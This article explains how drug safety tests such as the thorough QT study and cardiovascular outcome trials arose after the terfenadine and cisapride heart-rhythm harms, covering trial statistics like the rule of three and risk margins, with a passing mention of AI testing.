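# Drug tests required after missed harms: thorough QT studies, cardiovascular outcome trials and their lessons for AI testing

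## How drugs are tested before approval, and why rare harms get through

Regulators added two safety tests to drug development, the thorough QT study and the cardiovascular outcome trial, after medicines already on sale were suspected of harming the heart. A thorough QT study measures whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, the time the heart muscle takes to activate and recover electrically at each beat. A long interval is associated with a rare and sometimes fatal rhythm disturbance. Regulators in Europe, Japan and the US agreed on the test in 2005, after safety concerns about the antihistamine terfenadine and the heartburn drug cisapride. A cardiovascular outcome trial follows thousands of patients and counts their heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to ask for this kind of evidence on diabetes drugs in 2008, after safety concerns about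 one of them, rosiglitazone. Regulators later relaxed both requirements. Similarly, companies that build AI systems have recently started adding tests to their programmes after failures of their own.

The United States was adding drug-testing requirements in response to harms long before it required thorough QT studies or cardiovascular outcome trials. In 1938, after a toxic sulfanilamide elixir had killed more than 100 people, Congress required firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress added a requirement for clinical trials of both safety and effectiveness.

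### From animals to phase 3

Testing starts in the laboratory and in animals. Researchers dose animals to learn which amounts are poisonous and what the poisoning looks like, and the results help guide the doses in the first human study. Before any volunteer takes the drug, a US developer must send these data and a plan for that study to the FDA, which then has 30 days to object. The FDA cautions in *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, that laboratory and animal work is no substitute for studying how a drug interacts with the human body.

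Human trials run in three phases. Phase 1 takes several months and enrols 20 to 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are tested in patients with that cancer. Researchers study how much of the drug the body tolerates and which acute side effects appear. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred people with the disease and lasts from several months to two years. The FDA says this is too few people to show whether the drug works, but the phase adds safety data and helps researchers design phase 3. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and provides most of the safety data available at approval. Some of those patients are in the comparison group and never take the drug.

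Regulators have an agreed standard for how many people should take a drug in trials, and for how long, when it is meant for months or years of use against a condition that is not life-threatening. *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) is the European Medicines Agency's text of this guideline, which comes from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the US agree on common testing standards. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people would be treated in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. According to the guideline, a programme of this size should give a good picture of side effects that affect about 1 in 100 patients within three months, but is not expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

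Real programmes are not much bigger. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) counted the people who had received at least one dose of each of 200 medicines before European regulators approved them between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 people for standard medicines and 438 for medicines for rare diseases. For medicines intended for chronic use, the median was 2,338, but for 49 of those 84 medicines, fewer than 1,000 people had taken the drug for a year. An earlier British count, covering 1987 to 1989, found a similar median of 1,480 for successful applications.

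Trial participants also tend to be healthier than the people who later take the drugs. For an advisory meeting, FDA reviewer Patrick Archdeacon looked back at three diabetes drugs from before 2008 (slide set beginning with Chong, *Introductory Remarks*, 2018). The average participant was about 55 and had had diabetes for five to seven and a half years. People with diabetes have two to four times the usual risk of cardiovascular death, but the trials of one of the drugs, exenatide, excluded anyone who had had a heart attack, unstable angina or a coronary procedure in the previous year, and anyone with significant kidney disease. Exposure was also short. Of the 1,857 people who received exenatide, 334 took it for more than 50 weeks, but no placebo patient continued past week 28, so there was no comparison group after that. These choices were not necessarily careless, because the companies designed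 the trials to show that blood sugar falls, and that is harder to see in very ill participants.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a side effect never occurs without the drug, and that none of *n* treated patients has had it. How common could it still be? If the true rate is *p*, each patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

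(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p* when *p* is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to fellow surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients.

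With 100 patients the limit is 3%, the same assurance the ICH drafters claimed for their 100 one-year patients. With 1,500 it is 1 in 500, and with 3,000, twice the number the ICH guideline foresees, it is 1 in 1,000. Even if a drug harms none of the 3,000, its true rate of harm could be just under 1 in 1,000, and a drug that harms exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a one-in-twenty chance of harming none of them. Onakpoya (2017) makes the equivalent point in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* that it takes 3,000 subjects to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction. Even then, a doctor who sees a single collapse among thousands of patients may reasonably attribute it to something else.

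A harm that strikes 1 user in 10,000 has about a 16% chance of appearing at all among 1,708 trial participants, yet it would affect around 100 people if a million used the drug after approval. The rhythm disturbance associated with cisapride was of this rare kind. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), the FDA acknowledges that no database collected before approval can be large enough to detect every safety issue, and that some risks will emerge only once tens of thousands or millions of people use the product. Larger trials would help, but they would also delay drugs that patients are waiting for. Duijnhoven and colleagues therefore propose that 1,000 to 1,500 people take a chronic medicine for the long term before approval, rather than asking for much larger programmes overall.

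### Hazard ratios, confidence intervals and risk margins

The rule of three does not help with harms that also occur without the drug. Some patients in any large diabetes trial will have heart attacks, whatever they are taking, so researchers have to compare two groups. The usual measure is the hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event in the group taking the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means there is no difference between the groups.

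Lisa Yanoff, then acting deputy director of the FDA's diabetes division, gave an example in the slide set that begins with Chong's remarks, in which 316 patients on the drug and 295 on the comparator have an event. If the groups are equal in size and follow-up, the hazard ratio is about 316/295, or 1.07, which means the event rate is about 7% higher on the drug. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.92 to 1.25. The interval includes 1, so the trial has not shown that the drug does harm. But the data also fit an event rate up to 25% higher on the drug, so the trial has not shown that the drug is harmless, which no trial of finite size could do.

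Regulators deal with this by choosing a risk margin, the largest increase in risk that the trial must rule out. With a margin of 1.3, the drug in the example passes because the top of its interval is 1.25. If ten events moved from one group to the other, making the count 326 against 285, the hazard ratio would be 1.14 with an interval from 0.98 to 1.33, and the drug would fail. The trial would not have demonstrated harm, because the interval still includes 1, but it would have left too much uncertainty for the drug to pass.

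The width of the confidence interval depends almost entirely on the number of events rather than the number of patients. With two equal groups, the upper end is approximately the hazard ratio multiplied by exp(1.96 × 2/√*E*), where *E* is the total number of events. For 611 events the multiplier is about 1.17, which gives an upper end of 1.25 for a hazard ratio of 1.07. Because of the square root, a stricter margin requires many more events, as Yanoff's figures show. These figures are based on 3% of patients having an event each year and a 90% chance that the trial passes a drug that makes no difference to risk. The FDA chose the margins of 1.8 and 1.3 for diabetes drugs.

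| Risk margin | Events needed | Patient-years needed | Highest hazard ratio that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 2,933 | 1.32 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 | 1.04 |

Ordinary approval trials fall far short of these numbers. In the pooled phase 3 trials of the diabetes drug sitagliptin, 9 of 1,564 patients on the drug had a serious cardiac disorder, against 3 of 778 in the comparison group. The ratio is about 1.5, and a rough calculation gives an interval from 0.4 to 5.5, so the data are consistent with the drug halving the risk or multiplying it by five. Harms are even harder to detect in healthy participants because they have so few events. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that if 36 in 10,000 patients would have a heart attack without the drug, a trial would need about 60,000 people to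 detect a 43% increase, which a 2007 analysis had reported for rosiglitazone.

### Marker tests and outcome trials

One way around these numbers is to measure a marker associated with the harm, as a thorough QT study does, rather than wait for the harm itself. Every participant provides a measurement, whether or not they are harmed, so a modest study can detect an effect that might harm only one user in many thousands. Researchers still have to infer from the marker how many people will be harmed, and the study cannot detect harms that the drug causes through other mechanisms.

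Diabetes medicine had long relied on a marker of benefit, HbA1c, which is haemoglobin with glucose attached. Its level tracks a patient's average blood glucose over the previous two or three months. The FDA approves diabetes drugs for lowering HbA1c because long trials have established that lower glucose slows damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. The agency does not accept HbA1c as evidence of a drug's effect on heart attacks and strokes. As Yanoff put it, researchers can validate a marker for one outcome and not for another. In one British substudy of 537 patients, those who added metformin to their existing drug had a lower median HbA1c over four years than those who did not (7.7% against 8.2%), but more of them died of diabetes-related causes. Doctors who looked only at HbA1c would have seen an improvement. The substudy was small, so its result may well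 be misleading, and metformin remains an established treatment.

An outcome trial is a large randomised trial that counts the harms themselves. Nobody needs to know the mechanism beforehand, because if a drug causes heart attacks through a pathway that no pharmacologist has thought of, the heart attacks still show up in the count. But the investigators have to decide in advance which events to count, and they need many of them, which usually means enrolling older and sicker patients and following them for years. The trial can still miss a rare harm or an increase smaller than the risk margin. A regulator would learn almost nothing from a trial with 10,000 patients about a rhythm disturbance that affects 1 in 100,000.

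### Recommended tests and required ones

US law requires "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether a drug is safe, but does not list the tests. The FDA recommends specific tests in published guidance, where it routinely states that the recommendations create no legally enforceable duties and that companies may take another approach. A company can therefore legally decline to run a thorough QT study. But the FDA also decides whether the company's evidence is adequate for approval, and with years of investment at stake, most companies would rather not try to persuade its reviewers by other means.

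Once a drug is on the market, this leverage largely disappears. The company already has its approval, and a new safety trial may produce only unfavorable results for it. Until 2007, the FDA could compel studies after approval only in a few special situations, such as when it had approved a drug early on provisional evidence or had let a company postpone studies in children. Otherwise, it relied on companies agreeing to run studies. Congress changed this in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib. Section 505(o)(3) of the amended drug law lets the FDA legally require a company to run a study, known as a postmarketing requirement, either at approval or later if new safety information appears.

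The FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011) sets out the conditions on this power. The agency must identify a known serious risk, a signal of one, or data that indicate the potential for one. Evidence from chemically or pharmacologically related drugs can count. The agency may order an observational or laboratory study only if adverse event reports and routine surveillance will not be enough to assess the risk, and a clinical trial only if such a study will not be enough either.

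In practice, this means the FDA can order a trial only when it already has some reason to suspect the drug or a related one. Before approval, it likewise urges companies to target problems that animal data or related drugs have led them to suspect, and it acknowledges that nobody can predict every important risk. The test battery, the set of tests that regulators expect a product to pass before release, therefore grows largely out of harms that have already been discovered.

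## Terfenadine and cisapride, two drugs whose heart risk was recognised after approval

Terfenadine treats hay fever and cisapride treats night-time heartburn, but both drugs block the same potassium channel in heart cells, and the body relies on the same liver enzyme to clear them. Some patients who took either drug with a common medicine that disables the enzyme developed a dangerous heart rhythm, and some of them died.

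### The QT interval and torsade de pointes

At rest, the inside of a heart muscle cell is electrically negative compared with the outside. At each beat, sodium ions rush in and make it positive. Calcium ions then keep it positive for a fraction of a second while the cell contracts, and potassium ions flow out and return the cell to its resting state. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the sum of these changes through electrodes on the skin. The QT interval on the ECG trace, typically about 0.4 seconds, runs from the start of the Q wave, when the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) begin to activate, to the end of the T wave, when they finish recovering.

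The QT interval shortens when the heart speeds up, so researchers convert it to what it would be at 60 beats per minute and call the result QTc. One long-used formula divides the QT interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. At 75 beats per minute, the beats are 0.8 seconds apart, so a QT interval of 360 milliseconds (ms) gives a QTc of 360/√0.8, or about 402 ms. A healthy adult's QTc is usually below about 450 ms. According to the review *QT interval prolongation*, when a drug pushes QTc above 500 ms, the patient has a higher short-term risk of dying, whatever other illnesses they have.

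Each heartbeat ends as potassium flows out of the heart's cells, much of it through the hERG channel, a protein pore in the cell membrane. If a drug molecule lodges in the pore, potassium leaves more slowly, the cell takes longer to recover and the QT interval lengthens. *Iatrogenic QT Abnormalities and Fatal Arrhythmias* (Cubeddu, 2009) explains that many drugs can bind in the channel's water-repelling central cavity, even if they have little chemical resemblance to each other. This is why the same side effect turned up in medicines as different as the heart drug quinidine, the antibiotic erythromycin, the antipsychotic haloperidol and cisapride.

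A heart cell that stays positive for too long can fire again before it has fully recovered, because some of its calcium channels reopen. If the extra impulse spreads through muscle that has recovered in some regions but not others, it can set off torsade de pointes, a very fast rhythm of the ventricles. The French cardiologist Dessertenne first described it in 1966. The name means "twisting of the points", because the peaks on the ECG seem to twist around the baseline. During an episode the heart pumps little blood, and the patient may faint. Many episodes stop by themselves, but some turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver without pumping. Fibrillation is fatal unless someone restores a normal rhythm within minutes. The arrhythmia leaves no trace at autopsy, so a doctor may never suspect a drug.

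Most people with a long QT interval never develop torsade. Low blood potassium, a slow heartbeat, existing heart disease and being female all make it more likely. Estimates of how often drugs cause torsade differ by a factor of about ten. *Drug-induced QT prolongation and torsade de pointes*, an analysis of reports to the FDA, cites annual rates of 2.5 per million men and 4.0 per million women for QT prolongation and torsade together, and says that 10% to 20% of patients die. *Metabolic and electrolyte abnormalities as risk factors in drug-induced long QT syndrome* cites a study of hospital admissions that implies about 40 cases of torsade per million people a year. Even that may be too low, because counts often miss people who collapse outside hospital.

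### Terfenadine

Terfenadine went on sale in the US in 1985 under the name Seldane. It relieved allergies without making people drowsy, and by 1992 American pharmacies were dispensing it more than 50 million times a year, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter. Its manufacturer, Marion Merrell Dow, was preparing to sell it without a prescription.

When someone swallows a terfenadine tablet, hardly any terfenadine normally ends up in the blood, because an enzyme called CYP3A4 turns nearly all of it into fexofenadine as it passes through the gut wall and liver. Fexofenadine relieves the allergy and does not block the hERG channel. Terfenadine itself is a potent blocker, but *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses from animal data, notes that this had no visible effect as long as the enzyme was working.

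The antifungal drug ketoconazole and the antibiotic erythromycin both inhibit CYP3A4, as do substances in grapefruit juice. If a patient takes one of them with terfenadine, much of the terfenadine is not converted. It builds up in the blood until enough reaches the heart to delay its electrical recovery. Severe liver disease or an overdose can have the same result. Cubeddu notes that ketoconazole also inhibits the hERG channel directly, so it may have lengthened the QT interval in two ways.

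According to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, doctors at the National Naval Medical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, described the first recognised case of torsade associated with terfenadine, from the autumn of 1989. Monahan and colleagues published the case in 1990, and the FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use* summarises it. The patient was a 39-year-old woman who had been fainting on and off for two days. She had been prescribed terfenadine, 60 mg twice a day, and the antibiotic cefaclor, and had taken ketoconazole on her own initiative for a yeast infection. Her QTc was 655 ms, and she was having episodes of torsade. She had not overdosed on any drug, and a trial of terfenadine alone would not have reproduced her situation.

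The FDA met with its advisers in June 1990, and from August the labels of terfenadine and ketoconazole included precautions about taking them together, but cases continued. In May 1992 the agency learned of a 29-year-old woman who was taking terfenadine for allergies when she started ketoconazole for a nail fungus. She went to an emergency room with an irregular heartbeat. Doctors examined her and sent her home, and she died two days later. By the end of June the FDA had about 70 reports of serious cardiovascular events in patients on terfenadine, ten of them fatal.

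In July 1992 the FDA had Marion Merrell Dow add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, to terfenadine. It told doctors not to give the drug to anyone taking ketoconazole or erythromycin or with significant liver disease. It also said that a single dose of 360 mg, or six tablets, had been enough to cause heart problems. The company wrote to 600,000 doctors, but maintained in the letter that there was no conclusive evidence that terfenadine had caused these problems. Doctors were unlikely to avoid combining terfenadine with erythromycin by chance, because erythromycin was one of the most common antibiotics in the country, with 36 million prescriptions in 1990, many for respiratory infections.

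Two studies in 1993 supplied much of the missing evidence. Honig and colleagues gave terfenadine to six healthy volunteers for a week and then added ketoconazole. Unconverted terfenadine appeared in the blood of all six, and their average QTc rose from about 410 ms to about 490 ms. Four could not finish the planned course because the changes in their ECGs were too worrying. Woosley and colleagues found that terfenadine blocked the potassium current in isolated cat heart cells about as strongly as quinidine, a drug long known to cause torsade. Fexofenadine did not block it, even at much higher concentrations.

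Fexofenadine was also the substance that relieved the allergy, so patients could take it directly and get the benefit without the risk. The FDA approved it in 1996 and announced in January 1997 that it intended to withdraw terfenadine because a safer alternative now existed. The manufacturer stopped selling terfenadine in the US in early 1998, more than seven years after the first label change.

### Why the trials of terfenadine missed it

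The Pink Sheet compared the 70 reports with more than 200 million patients treated, which is about one report for every 3 million patients. Doctors report only a small share of the side effects they see, between 1% and 10% according to experts cited by Willman (2000), who investigated the FDA's drug approvals for the *Los Angeles Times*. If they are right, the true rate was between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 300,000, and 1 in 100,000 is a reasonable middle figure. At that rate, by the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 300,000 patients on the drug to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A programme with 3,000 patients would have had a 3% chance.

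Even 300,000 patients might not have been enough, because trial investigators often exclude people who take other medicines, and the danger came largely from combinations. The risk inside a trial could therefore have been far lower than 1 in 100,000, although it was far higher for someone taking ketoconazole. Honig's team needed only six volunteers because they gave the combination deliberately and measured QTc.

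Companies recorded ECGs while developing terfenadine, but cardiologists apparently read them by eye or with callipers and did not identify any QT prolongation (Pater, 2005, *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*). One millimetre on standard ECG paper represents 40 ms, so a reader can easily miss a shift of a few milliseconds, and terfenadine had only a small effect without an interacting drug. There was also no routine laboratory test for the problem at the time. Doctors knew that torsade could occur when patients started certain drugs for abnormal heart rhythms, and had seen it more rarely with psychiatric drugs and with intravenous erythromycin in very sick patients, but they had little reason to expect it from a hay fever tablet.

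### Cisapride

The FDA had far more evidence of heart risk when it approved cisapride, under the name Propulsid, on 29 July 1993. Three years earlier, it had warned the public about terfenadine and a similar antihistamine, astemizole. In the company's US studies of cisapride, 48 of 1,993 patients on the drug (2.4%) had developed disorders of heart rate or rhythm, according to Willman, and ECGs showed that it lengthened the QT interval. The FDA's medical reviewer, Andre Dubois, noted the rhythm disorders, judged that the risk seemed very low and recommended approval with a label that mentioned possible cardiac effects.

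Dubois worked in the division for gastrointestinal drugs, and nobody consulted the agency's heart specialists before the approval. Raymond Lipicky, who led them, argued in a journal article the following month that any risk of death from a drug that prolonged the QT interval would probably be unacceptable unless the drug saved lives. A heartburn drug would have been unlikely to meet that standard.

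Janet Woodcock, who took charge of the FDA's drug review centre ten months after cisapride's approval, told Willman that in 1993 the danger from QT-prolonging drugs for conditions other than heart disease "was not well appreciated". There is some support for this. Cardiologists had long regarded a longer QT interval as a sign that a drug for abnormal heart rhythms was working. When academics, FDA doctors and company scientists met in Philadelphia in 1993, they mainly discussed whether QT prolongation was beneficial or harmful. Opinion shifted decisively only in November 1994, when investigators stopped a trial of d-sotalol, which acts purely by prolonging the QT interval, because more patients were dying on it than on placebo. But the FDA had put a boxed warning about QT prolongation on terfenadine a year before it approved cisapride. The 2.4% figure is weak evidence on its own, because minor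 rhythm disturbances are common, but together with the ECGs it was a good reason to ask a cardiologist.

By January 1995 the FDA was telling Janssen, the manufacturer, that recent reports showed that cisapride prolonged the QT interval and might have killed patients. Janssen replied that these were not "clean" cases, meaning that other illnesses or medicines might have been to blame. Stephen Fredd, the FDA official at the meeting, answered that unequivocal evidence was unlikely outside a controlled study.

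Large studies of ordinary patients also left cisapride's heart risk uncertain. *Systematic review*, an overview of drugs that act on the gut in the same way as cisapride, reports that early experience, including follow-up of more than 23,000 patients after approval, suggested the drug was very safe. A later study of almost 37,000 patients in Britain and Canada found no clear excess of serious rhythm disorders, but its 95% confidence interval, from 0.2 to 9.8, was too wide to rule out a large increase.

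Meanwhile, paediatricians were prescribing cisapride to many infants with reflux. The FDA had approved it only for adults, but US doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other uses. In August 1996 the agency told the company that cisapride was "not approvable" for children but, as was its usual practice, did not publish the decision. Eight children aged six or under had died in the studies before approval. A later FDA review found no clear evidence that the drug was the main cause, but could not rule out that it had contributed to several of the deaths.

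The FDA counted 341 reports of heart rhythm abnormalities in patients taking cisapride between July 1993 and December 1999, 80 of them fatal. These included 107 reports of torsade. In 126 cases the patient had also taken a drug that inhibits CYP3A4, the enzyme that clears both cisapride and terfenadine. Unlike terfenadine, cisapride blocks the hERG channel even at ordinary blood levels, and *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* notes that it can lengthen the QT interval without an interacting drug. Dose probably mattered too, since American doctors could prescribe up to 80 mg a day, twice the European maximum, and the rate of reports was about ten times higher in the US. Willman counted 302 reports of deaths in which cisapride was the leading suspect. Neither count gives the true number of deaths, because a report does not prove that the drug was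 responsible, and many deaths go unreported.

### Why the label warnings failed

The FDA and Janssen revised cisapride's label five times in about five years. In June 1998 they expanded the boxed warning to list the medicines and illnesses that ruled out using the drug, and Janssen wrote to doctors about the change. These medicines included drugs that block cisapride's breakdown and drugs that themselves prolong the QT interval.

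Smalley and colleagues examined whether the FDA's regulatory action changed how doctors prescribed cisapride. They used the records of two managed care organisations and one state Medicaid programme (public insurance for people on low incomes) to count the cisapride users who had a condition or a second prescription that should have ruled the drug out. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which helped to fund the research, reported the results in *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*.

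| Site | Year before the June 1998 warning | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Managed care organisation A | 26% | 24% |
| Managed care organisation B | 30% | 28% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

At each site, the share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell by only two percentage points. Doctors had already received several weaker warnings, so the study's figures measure only what the 1998 warning added. They also don't show whether fewer people were taking cisapride overall. Even so, more than half of the patients on the drug in the Medicaid programme still had a documented reason not to take it a year after the FDA had listed those reasons.

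For a warning like this to work, the doctor has to read and remember a list of interacting drugs, find out what other doctors have prescribed, and know whether the patient has heart disease or low potassium. Even then, the patient may start a new medicine months later, or take one left over at home, as the woman in the first terfenadine case may have done with her ketoconazole.

Janssen (2000) told doctors in the letter announcing the end of sales that about 85% of the 341 cases occurred in patients with known risk factors. Better prescribing would have prevented many of these, but about 50 patients had no known risk factor, so even perfect compliance with the label would not have protected them. The FDA (2000) said that March that general access still posed unacceptable risks despite repeated label revisions. Janssen stopped marketing cisapride in the US on 14 July. Florence Houn, an FDA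 official, told an advisory committee that "the labeling probably was not effective", and Woodcock said the agency could no longer rely on label precautions alone to resolve safety concerns.

Trying warnings first was defensible, because withdrawing a drug also takes it away from people who benefit and are at low risk. Janssen said families had pleaded for their children to keep access to cisapride. The company set up a restricted programme for patients for whom every standard treatment had failed, with an ECG and laboratory tests before they started and at regular intervals afterwards. The British regulator rejected a similar scheme that September on the grounds that it would not protect the public adequately.

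The FDA used the same approach for grepafloxacin, an antibiotic approved in November 1997. Its label disclosed that the drug had prolonged the QT interval in healthy volunteers, but omitted the deaths of two trial patients who, according to an FDA reviewer, might have died of rhythm disturbances. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew grepafloxacin less than two years later because of its effect on the QT interval, when safer antibiotics were available. By then, the drug was a suspected cause of 13 reported deaths.

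### Earlier withdrawals in Europe

European regulators had seen the problem before cisapride reached the US. Between 1988 and 1991, three drugs left the market in Britain and other European countries because they prolonged the QT interval and caused torsade. Prenylamine (1988) and lidoflazine (1989) treated angina, chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood, and terodiline (1991) treated urinary incontinence. None of the three was on sale in the US, which may help explain why American officials outside cardiology were slower to see a pattern.

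Reports increased sharply once doctors knew what to look for. The FDA's database contained 2,194 reports of QT prolongation or torsade from 1969 to 1998, and 93% of them dated from the last ten years. More people were taking drugs with this side effect, but doctors also often report old cases only after they hear that a drug may be to blame, as happened with terodiline. Patients had probably been coming to harm for longer than the earlier figures suggest.

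European regulators also disagreed about whether a new drug's benefits justified the risk when it lengthened the QT interval but had not caused torsade in trials. In 1995 and 1996 the British regulator approved two such drugs, the antipsychotic sertindole, which lengthened the interval by more than 20 ms, and the antihistamine mizolastine, which had a modest effect. Regulators in other EU countries judged the two drugs quite differently.

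Partly to settle such disputes, the EU's scientific committee for medicines published a paper in December 1997 on how companies should assess QT prolongation in drugs not meant for the heart. The committee recommended laboratory studies of a drug's electrical effects before anyone took it. In human trials, it wanted experienced cardiologists to measure the ECGs by hand and researchers to compare changes in QTc with the amount of drug in the blood. At the same meeting the committee adopted its first guidance on drug interactions, so it addressed both parts of the terfenadine problem. Companies and clinical investigators objected strongly to the extra ECG work, though industry later contributed considerable research on the question.

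Canada's regulator followed with its own guidance in 2001. In 2002 it joined the FDA in proposing a dedicated human study of each new drug's effect on the ECG, and the ICH took up the proposal in early 2003. ICH members adopted the resulting guideline, E14, in May 2005, after about two years instead of the usual three or four. They adopted a companion guideline on laboratory and animal tests, S7B, the same day. By the early 2010s the ICH had adopted more than 60 guidelines, and only these two were about a single safety problem.

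By then there were many cases besides terfenadine and cisapride. Companies and regulators withdrew 38 drugs from markets around the world between 1990 and March 2006, ten of them because of QT prolongation or torsade. Only liver damage accounted for more, with 14. The introduction to E14, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes for the EU, also refers to a series of drugs that had caused torsade. Some had left the market, and others had become second-choice treatments.

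## The thorough QT study and how it works

In a thorough QT study, researchers give a new drug to volunteers, usually healthy ones, record their electrocardiograms (ECGs) over the following hours and compare their QTc with measurements taken after a placebo. The researchers are looking for an average lengthening of about 5 ms, or a little over 1% of a normal QT interval, and don't expect any volunteer to develop torsade de pointes. The ICH set out the design in its E14 guideline, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005). The study's fairly narrow purpose is to decide how closely the company should monitor patients' hearts in its later, larger trials.

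### Laboratory and animal tests

The companion guideline, S7B, *The Non-Clinical Evaluation of the Potential for Delayed Ventricular Repolarization* (2005), covers testing without human volunteers. In it, the ICH recommends a test on cells and a test on live animals, and suggests that companies consider running both before the first person takes the drug.

For the cell test, researchers often add the human gene for the hERG channel to cells that don't come from the heart. They measure the potassium current through the channel while raising the drug's concentration past the highest level they expect in patients' blood. Every experiment includes a known blocker to show that the cells respond. This test would have shown that terfenadine blocks the potassium current, as Woosley's experiments on cat heart cells did.

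For the animal test, researchers record ECGs in species such as dogs, monkeys or guinea pigs. Rats and mice are unsuitable because the adults rely mainly on a different potassium current to end each heartbeat. Live animals break drugs down but heart cells in a dish hardly do, so a cell test on the original drug can miss a harmful breakdown product. Animals also have the full set of ion channels, and some drugs act on several of them at once.

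A company then weighs these results alongside other evidence, including whether related drugs lengthen the QT interval, as some antihistamines, antipsychotics and antibiotics do. The ICH lists laboratory and animal data among the factors that could reduce the need for a thorough QT study. But *Clinical evaluation of QT/QTc prolongation and proarrhythmic potential for nonantiarrhythmic drugs* (2006), a commentary on E14, noted that regulators in different regions disagreed about how much weight to give these data and how well a negative thorough QT study predicts safety in patients.

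### Which drugs need the study

E14 applies to most new drugs that reach the bloodstream. It doesn't generally cover drugs for abnormal heart rhythms, because some of them work by lengthening the QT interval. A company may also need to study an older drug if it proposes a new dose or a new way of giving the drug that would lead to much higher levels in the blood.

*Update on ICH E14 S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* (2021) says the products usually exempt include monoclonal antibodies and other large proteins, which are unlikely to affect the heart's ion channels, and many skin preparations, which hardly enter the blood. Drugs for advanced cancer do not need a separate study either. Johannesen (2014) notes that the FDA expects one for almost everything else. The guideline is non-binding, but the ICH states that failing to assess a drug's QT effect adequately can justify delaying or refusing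 approval.

The standard design does not always suit cancer drugs. Many are too toxic to give to healthy people, and patients cannot always go without treatment while researchers collect placebo readings. The prostate cancer drug apalutamide needs at least eight weeks of dosing to reach a steady level in the body. *An open-label, multicenter, phase Ib study investigating the effect of apalutamide* tested the drug in patients without a placebo comparison, on the grounds that giving cancer patients a placebo for that long would be unethical.

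### The four treatments

The standard study compares four treatments:

- a placebo
- the dose that patients will take
- a dose well above it
- a positive control, which is a drug already known to lengthen QTc slightly

*Evaluation of the Effect of Momelotinib on Cardiac Repolarization* describes a typical thorough QT study of a drug for a bone marrow cancer. Each of the 48 healthy volunteers took four treatments on separate occasions: 200 mg of momelotinib, 800 mg of momelotinib, a placebo and the antibiotic moxifloxacin. The researchers randomly assigned six volunteers to each of eight treatment sequences.

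Researchers call this a crossover design. Because it compares each person with themselves, differences between people do not obscure the result, and the study needs fewer volunteers. The design works badly for a drug that stays in the body for weeks, since the drug would still be present during the next treatment. In those cases, researchers give each treatment to a separate group.

The ICH suggests excluding anyone whose QTc is repeatedly above 450 ms, who has a condition such as heart failure or low potassium, or who takes another drug that lengthens the interval. These are the people most likely to develop torsade, so leaving them out protects them. It also means the study measures the drug's effect on healthy hearts, so researchers have to study vulnerable patients separately.

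### Why volunteers take a high dose

Terfenadine became dangerous when something raised its level in the blood. A company could never test a new drug alongside every medicine, illness and food that might raise its level. But the degree of channel block depends on how much of the drug reaches the heart, regardless of the cause. A company can therefore give a dose large enough to produce the high blood levels these factors could cause, and then measure QTc.

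The ICH recommends testing "substantial multiples of the anticipated maximum therapeutic exposure" if volunteers can tolerate them. Alternatively, researchers can block the enzyme that clears the drug, as Honig's team did by adding ketoconazole to terfenadine. The multiple varies between studies. The momelotinib volunteers took up to four times the lower dose. *No Evidence of QTc Interval Prolongation With Baxdrostat Treatment* reports on volunteers who took up to 32 mg of a blood pressure drug, when the highest dose being assessed for patients with high blood pressure was 2 mg.

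A high dose does not reproduce every interaction. If the second medicine also blocks the hERG channel, as ketoconazole does, the two effects may add up, and a large dose of the new drug alone will not show the combined effect. The ICH relies partly on the label to address this, and the label should warn doctors about combining drugs that lengthen the QT interval. The method also depends on the company knowing how high blood levels could rise in practice. If the company underestimates an interaction, even the high dose may be too low.

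### Why the study needs a positive control

When a study finds no effect, either the drug does not lengthen QTc or the study failed to detect the change. For example, the ECG readers may have been inconsistent, or staff may have taken the recordings at the wrong times. A placebo group cannot distinguish between these explanations. Companies had recorded ECGs while developing terfenadine and had not found any prolongation. A positive control would have shown whether their methods could detect a change of a few milliseconds.

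Moxifloxacin is the usual positive control because a single 400 mg dose lengthens QTc by a predictable amount within a few hours. Researchers have reason to trust a reassuring result for the new drug only if the same ECG readers and equipment detect that effect.

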